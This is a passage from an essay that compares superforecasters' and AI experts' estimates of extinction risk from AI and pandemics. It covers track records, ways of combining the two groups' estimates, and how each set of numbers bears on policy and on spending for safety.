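The case for trusting superforecasters about 2100 rests on habits that don't depend on the subject. Their probabilities tend to match how often things happen, they look for evidence against their own views, and they aren't easily swayed by dramatic stories. In the Good Judgment Project, these habits worked on questions as different as bond yields and naval clashes in the South China Sea. Tetlock and colleagues report that people who think forecasting can be improved also argue that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that some abrupt break had made the past useless as a guide. They add that people who think in certainties tend to forecast badly.

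That argument supports giving the record some weight, but it doesn't establish how much. The forecasts about bond yields and naval clashes covered different subjects but had similar deadlines and probabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training even between tasks that differ only on the surface. They also expected people who revise their beliefs quickly over short periods to be more useful in tournaments about existential risk than visionaries who see far ahead. Revising quickly helps little with a single forecast for 2100 unless informative news arrives in the meantime.

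Resistance to dramatic stories is also hard to assess from a record in which no disaster happened, because someone who dismissed every such story would have scored well too. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the 1997 forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists had originally scored better than the generalists, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better), but after the rescoring they did worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. The researchers also wonder whether top forecasters might be adapted to ordinary variation, and so be especially prone to error when a few enormous events matter more than everything else.

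Feedback normally corrects a bad choice of reference class. A forecaster who compares an Italian government crisis with the wrong set of earlier crises finds out within months and chooses better next time. Nobody will find out in time whether AI is more like earlier technologies or more like the arrival of a more intelligent species. Superforecasters practice choosing comparisons, so their choice is plausibly still better than most people's, but they practiced on questions with many past cases to choose from. In the 2023 study, many people on both sides told Rosenberg and colleagues that they weren't claiming to make confident predictions about the distant future.

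Humanity's record is also hard to learn from because anyone alive to check it will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk of extinction was high or low. This matters less for nuclear war, since people would survive many possible nuclear wars and could score the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues write that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. But at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is only 28%, so the fact that none occurred is some evidence against a risk that high.

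The XPT's question about catastrophe largely avoids this problem too, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive. Most of the disagreement about AI is over whether such a catastrophe will happen, and neither side has a past AI catastrophe to learn from.

### The same test for experts

AI experts also have no record of accurate forecasts over decades, and the lack of feedback affects them just as much. Their better forecasts of language models covered less than three years. They also gave their estimates as percentages, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether a typical expert might have said 1 in 50,000 if the institute had asked differently.

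The long-range study gives experts some support, because nuclear specialists kept their advantage over generalists for 25 years, although specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood science and engineering, while borders depend on politics. By that reasoning, knowledge of computer chips and training methods could help experts forecast what AI will be able to do. Whether governments would control dangerous systems in time looks more like the border questions. The question of what goals such systems would have fits neither category well, because the science is immature and there are no past cases, whereas nuclear specialists could study the countries that already had the bomb.

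Experts may also exaggerate the danger they study because it makes their work seem important. Karger and colleagues expected specialists to raise more false alarms about events that fit their theories. Tetlock expected some of this among the nuclear specialists too, but when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. People who study a danger don't necessarily overstate it. Still, the accuracy of forecasts above 50% is weak evidence about whether someone's 3% should have been 0.4%, and the study compared those specialists with educated generalists, not with superforecasters.

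The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to find out how far skill carries over from short-range to long-range questions in both groups. It plans to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who did best on the 2024 questions also do best on the 2050 ones, that would be the first good evidence that either group's short-range accuracy is some guide to its accuracy 28 years ahead.

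## What each side takes the gap to show

The XPT's questions for 2050 won't resolve for another 24 years, but people already have to decide how to interpret its two estimates. Some trust the superforecasters' 0.38%, some the AI experts' 3%, and some combine the two. Others think the choice hardly matters, either because both numbers are too unreliable to use or because both are alarmingly high.

### The case for the superforecasters

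The most detailed defense of the superforecasters' numbers is Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it helps someone build a deadly virus. Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters, rather than the experts, are right about engineered pathogens. Most of Clancy's reasons also apply to AI.

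One reason is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general might well choose to study them, whereas Clancy sees no reason why people who are too optimistic should take up forecasting. Forecasters also find out when they were too optimistic, while an expert's pessimism may never be tested.

Clancy cites the XPT's forecasts for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters as evidence of general pessimism. Although AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third.

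But this comparison groups people by how much they worry about AI, not by whether they are experts. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate for extinction from natural causes, so even if general pessimism explains why individuals disagree, it may not explain why the two groups do.

Selection may also have narrowed the gap. Karger suggests in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that the most worried experts may have been too busy reducing the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were just wrong.

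Clancy also cites two studies of forecasting records. In the first, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programs two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the result. In the second, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and the lower ends to 1.23. One attack occurred, which Clancy takes as modest support for lower estimates. The support is very modest because, if attacks are independent, exactly one attack is only about twice as likely when 1.23 are expected as when 2.75 are.

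Clancy's remaining reason is based on intersubjective accuracy, which is how well people predicted others' answers. The most accurate fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. FRI later found no such pattern for accuracy about real events, so this reason is now much weaker.

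### The case for the AI experts

Alexander's estimate of the risk was 33% when the tournament's results came out in 2023, eleven times the experts' median. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he wishes people who think the moon landing was fake would trust experts over their own judgment, so it seemed hypocritical not to defer to experts himself. But his own sense of the evidence barely changed, and he compromised by lowering his estimate to 20% to 25%.

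He lowered his odds of human extinction from AI by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in response to the tournament. To match the experts' median, he would have had to lower them by a factor of 16, and to match the superforecasters' median, by a factor of about 130.

He thought many participants knew too little about AI for their numbers to deserve more than that. He also noticed that the XPT hadn't asked about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He guessed that its forecasters gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and superintelligence only an even chance of following, which would make superintelligence about 40% likely overall. They could then see a lower risk of AI catastrophe than he did, even if they were no more confident that people could control such a system. On this view, the experts deserve more weight because they know more about how far AI is likely to advance.

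After the 2023 study, Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* that he wouldn't keep lowering his estimate each time FRI got the same result. That was reasonable, since FRI had recruited the study's skeptics from the XPT because of their low forecasts, and lowering his estimate again would have counted many of the same people twice. He also wondered whether the median is a good guide on questions that split superforecasters into two camps, as he suspected AI risk did.

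By mid-2026, AI experts, including many safety advocates, had outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. For the essay, he tried two AI forecasting programs of the kind that now roughly match the best human forecasters. He asked them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's political allies are putting their money and energy into this idea.

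Alexander decided that the question was outside what the programs were good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look", because he had rejected their judgment the first time it seriously conflicted with his worldview. His argument against the XPT's superforecasters has the same weakness. Anyone can say that an unwelcome forecast is outside the forecaster's competence, so the objection is more convincing from someone who said beforehand which questions they would trust the forecaster on.

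The best reply is that knowing about AI helps more with some parts of the problem than with others. The experts were better at predicting test scores, but the risk also depends on how governments react and how hard people are to kill. The skeptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their views after learning more about the case for AI risk. Superforecasters on FRI's expert panel now expect AGI slightly sooner than the panel's experts do. If they still give lower estimates of extinction risk, underestimating the pace of AI no longer explains the difference well.

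### Combining the two estimates

Someone who can't decide which group to trust might want a number in between. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who give a claim a 1% and a 10% chance, and a listener with no idea which of them to believe. It recommends the plain average, 5.5%. The popular alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so the result is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

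For the XPT's medians, the odds are 0.00381 and 0.0309, and the calculation is:

√(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%

The table compares the two rules. Its last row uses Claire and Riley, the pair from the 2023 study who were furthest apart.

| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% (XPT) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% and 20% (2023 study) | 10% | 1.7% |
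| One in a billion and 30% (Claire and Riley) | 15% | 0.002% |

The choice of rule makes little difference to the XPT's result, but it changes the 2023 study's result by a factor of six. The XPT's two groups differ by a factor of eight, so the rule can affect an estimate nearly as much as which group one believes.

The plain average is correct if exactly one side has the right probability and you have no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which makes it about 10% overall. The average hardly depends on how low the skeptics' estimate is, and would still be 10% if they had said zero.

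The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense than a plain average if both estimates are rough measurements of the same thing, each equally likely to put the odds too high or too low. It also fits Bayes's rule better. Suppose both sides in the 2023 study saw evidence that tripled their odds. The geometric mean would triple too, whether you combined the estimates before or after the evidence. The plain average would be 25% if you combined them before and 22% if you combined them after. But the geometric mean gives a lot of weight to extremely confident forecasts. Claire's one in a billion pulls the combined estimate close to zero despite Riley's 30%, and a single forecast of zero would make it exactly zero.

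The plain average seems the better choice for the 2023 study because the two sides had seen much of the same evidence but chose different historical comparisons for AI. If one of those comparisons is roughly right, a compromise of 1.7% is wrong whichever one it is. But both rules always give an answer between the two estimates, so neither allows for Karger's warning that both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

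### The case for using neither

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard both groups' estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt people who benefit from those models, and the government would owe them an explanation. A forecaster's estimate of 3% wouldn't be an adequate explanation unless the forecaster could support it with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI.

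Past frequencies work well for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that there have been too few for a good trendline, and that any trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

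Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy the world's agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves judgment, which varied widely among the XPT's participants. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%. At least a quarter of the experts gave estimates below the superforecasters' median.

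Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust on this question, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would score better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

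These numbers depend heavily on the setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them separately, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a chance below 1%. If both answered the same questions, detecting the exaggeration with the logarithmic score would take roughly 100,000 questions. If those questions were also all about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That is still far more than any tournament has included, and success with other rare events might not carry over to AI. But researchers could detect this kind of exaggeration, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable".

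Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how policymakers interpret these estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

If forced to choose between the two groups' forecasts, they would use the superforecasters', because in past research specialists forecast less well than people trained in forecasting. They suspect that even those numbers are too high, since people who worry about extinction risks may be more likely to take up forecasting. They oppose restrictions on AI development and favor policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

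Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their blog, AI Snake Oil, replied that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander agreed that good policies should help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that doesn't regulate AI also relies on an estimate of the risk, even if it never writes one down. Clancy puts the burden on the other side, treating the XPT's forecasts of biological risk as the best anyone can produce, so critics have to explain why those forecasts shouldn't be the default.

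### The case for acting on either

Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study found their own numbers alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one saying "for us a 1% risk is a high risk" and another calling the overall risk "far too high considering the stakes". One of the two experts in the group commented on Astral Codex Ten that the skeptics broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high, and that AI risk was a serious and neglected problem. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12%, near the bottom of that range.

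Economists can check this intuition against what people will pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values each death prevented at the equivalent of $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

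If the XPT's risks were spread evenly up to 2100, about a quarter of each would fall within any two decades. By the same arithmetic, the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% would justify spending at most about 0.5% of GDP a year, and the experts' 3% would justify nearly 4%. These limits assume that the spending would remove the risk entirely. The superforecasters also put most of the risk after 2050, which weakens the case for spending so much now.

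*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* suggests converting the forecasts into expected deaths. A catastrophe, as the XPT defines it, kills at least 800 million people, so the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of one caused by AI amounts to at least 17 million expected deaths, and the experts' 12% amounts to at least 96 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. With billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, and they consider it very unwise to do that because of a number with no method behind it.

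The skeptics' claim is easier to defend for some policies than for others. Safety research is much less expensive than stopping AI, which would also mean giving up whatever good AI would have done. A 0.38% risk could easily justify the research but not the ban, while a 20% risk might justify both. So people who agree that the risk is too high can still disagree about the most important policies.

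### Testing a decision against both numbers

Karger says in the interview that the tournament did little to change his beliefs about these risks, and he doesn't tell others which group to believe. He suggests testing any decision that depends on the risk against both groups' estimates. If both lead to the same decision, there is no need to choose between the groups, but if they don't, the decision maker should be less confident in the decision.

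Rodriguez, the interviewer, brought up Clancy's study, and Karger called it a useful example. Clancy asks whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. A pause would reduce people's income and health, but it would also delay the time when many people could engineer a pandemic. Clancy uses the XPT's forecasts to estimate how dangerous each year of that period would be. The third row of the table compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and leaves out the possibility of extinction.

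| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of dying because of the new dangers | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Benefit of a dollar spent on science | 68 times | 48 times |
| How much the future must be worth for a pause to be better | 18,967 years | 95 years |

If extinction is left out, the conclusion passes Karger's test. Science is well worth the danger on either forecast. The yearly chance of dying would have to reach about 0.13% before the danger outweighed the benefits.

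Extinction changes this because it would also destroy everything that might come later. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present well-being. On the superforecasters' numbers, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. On the experts' numbers it is worth about 8 days, because they expect more deaths from pandemics. Dividing these benefits by the yearly chance of extinction gives, to a close approximation, the last row of the table:

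- Superforecasters: 0.0303 ÷ 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years
- Experts: 0.0217 ÷ 0.0002286 ≈ 95 years

Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another thousand years should want faster science if the superforecasters are right and a pause if the experts are right. The same holds for an economist who gives less weight to the distant future by discounting it at 1.1% a year, the lowest rate that US government guidance recommended in 2023 for very long-term effects.

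Even if the forecasts are combined, whether a pause is better depends on how they are combined. With Clancy's three-to-one weights in favor of the superforecasters, an arithmetic mean gives a yearly extinction chance of 0.0058%, and a pause is better if the future is worth more than about 500 years. A geometric mean with the same weights gives about 0.00055%, which raises the threshold to more than 5,000 years.

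Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late, and a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defenses sooner. That leaves a chance of about 6% (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He acknowledges that the losses in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he distrusts a model that reaches so far beyond historical experience. He recommends funding faster science and protection against pandemics as separate goals.
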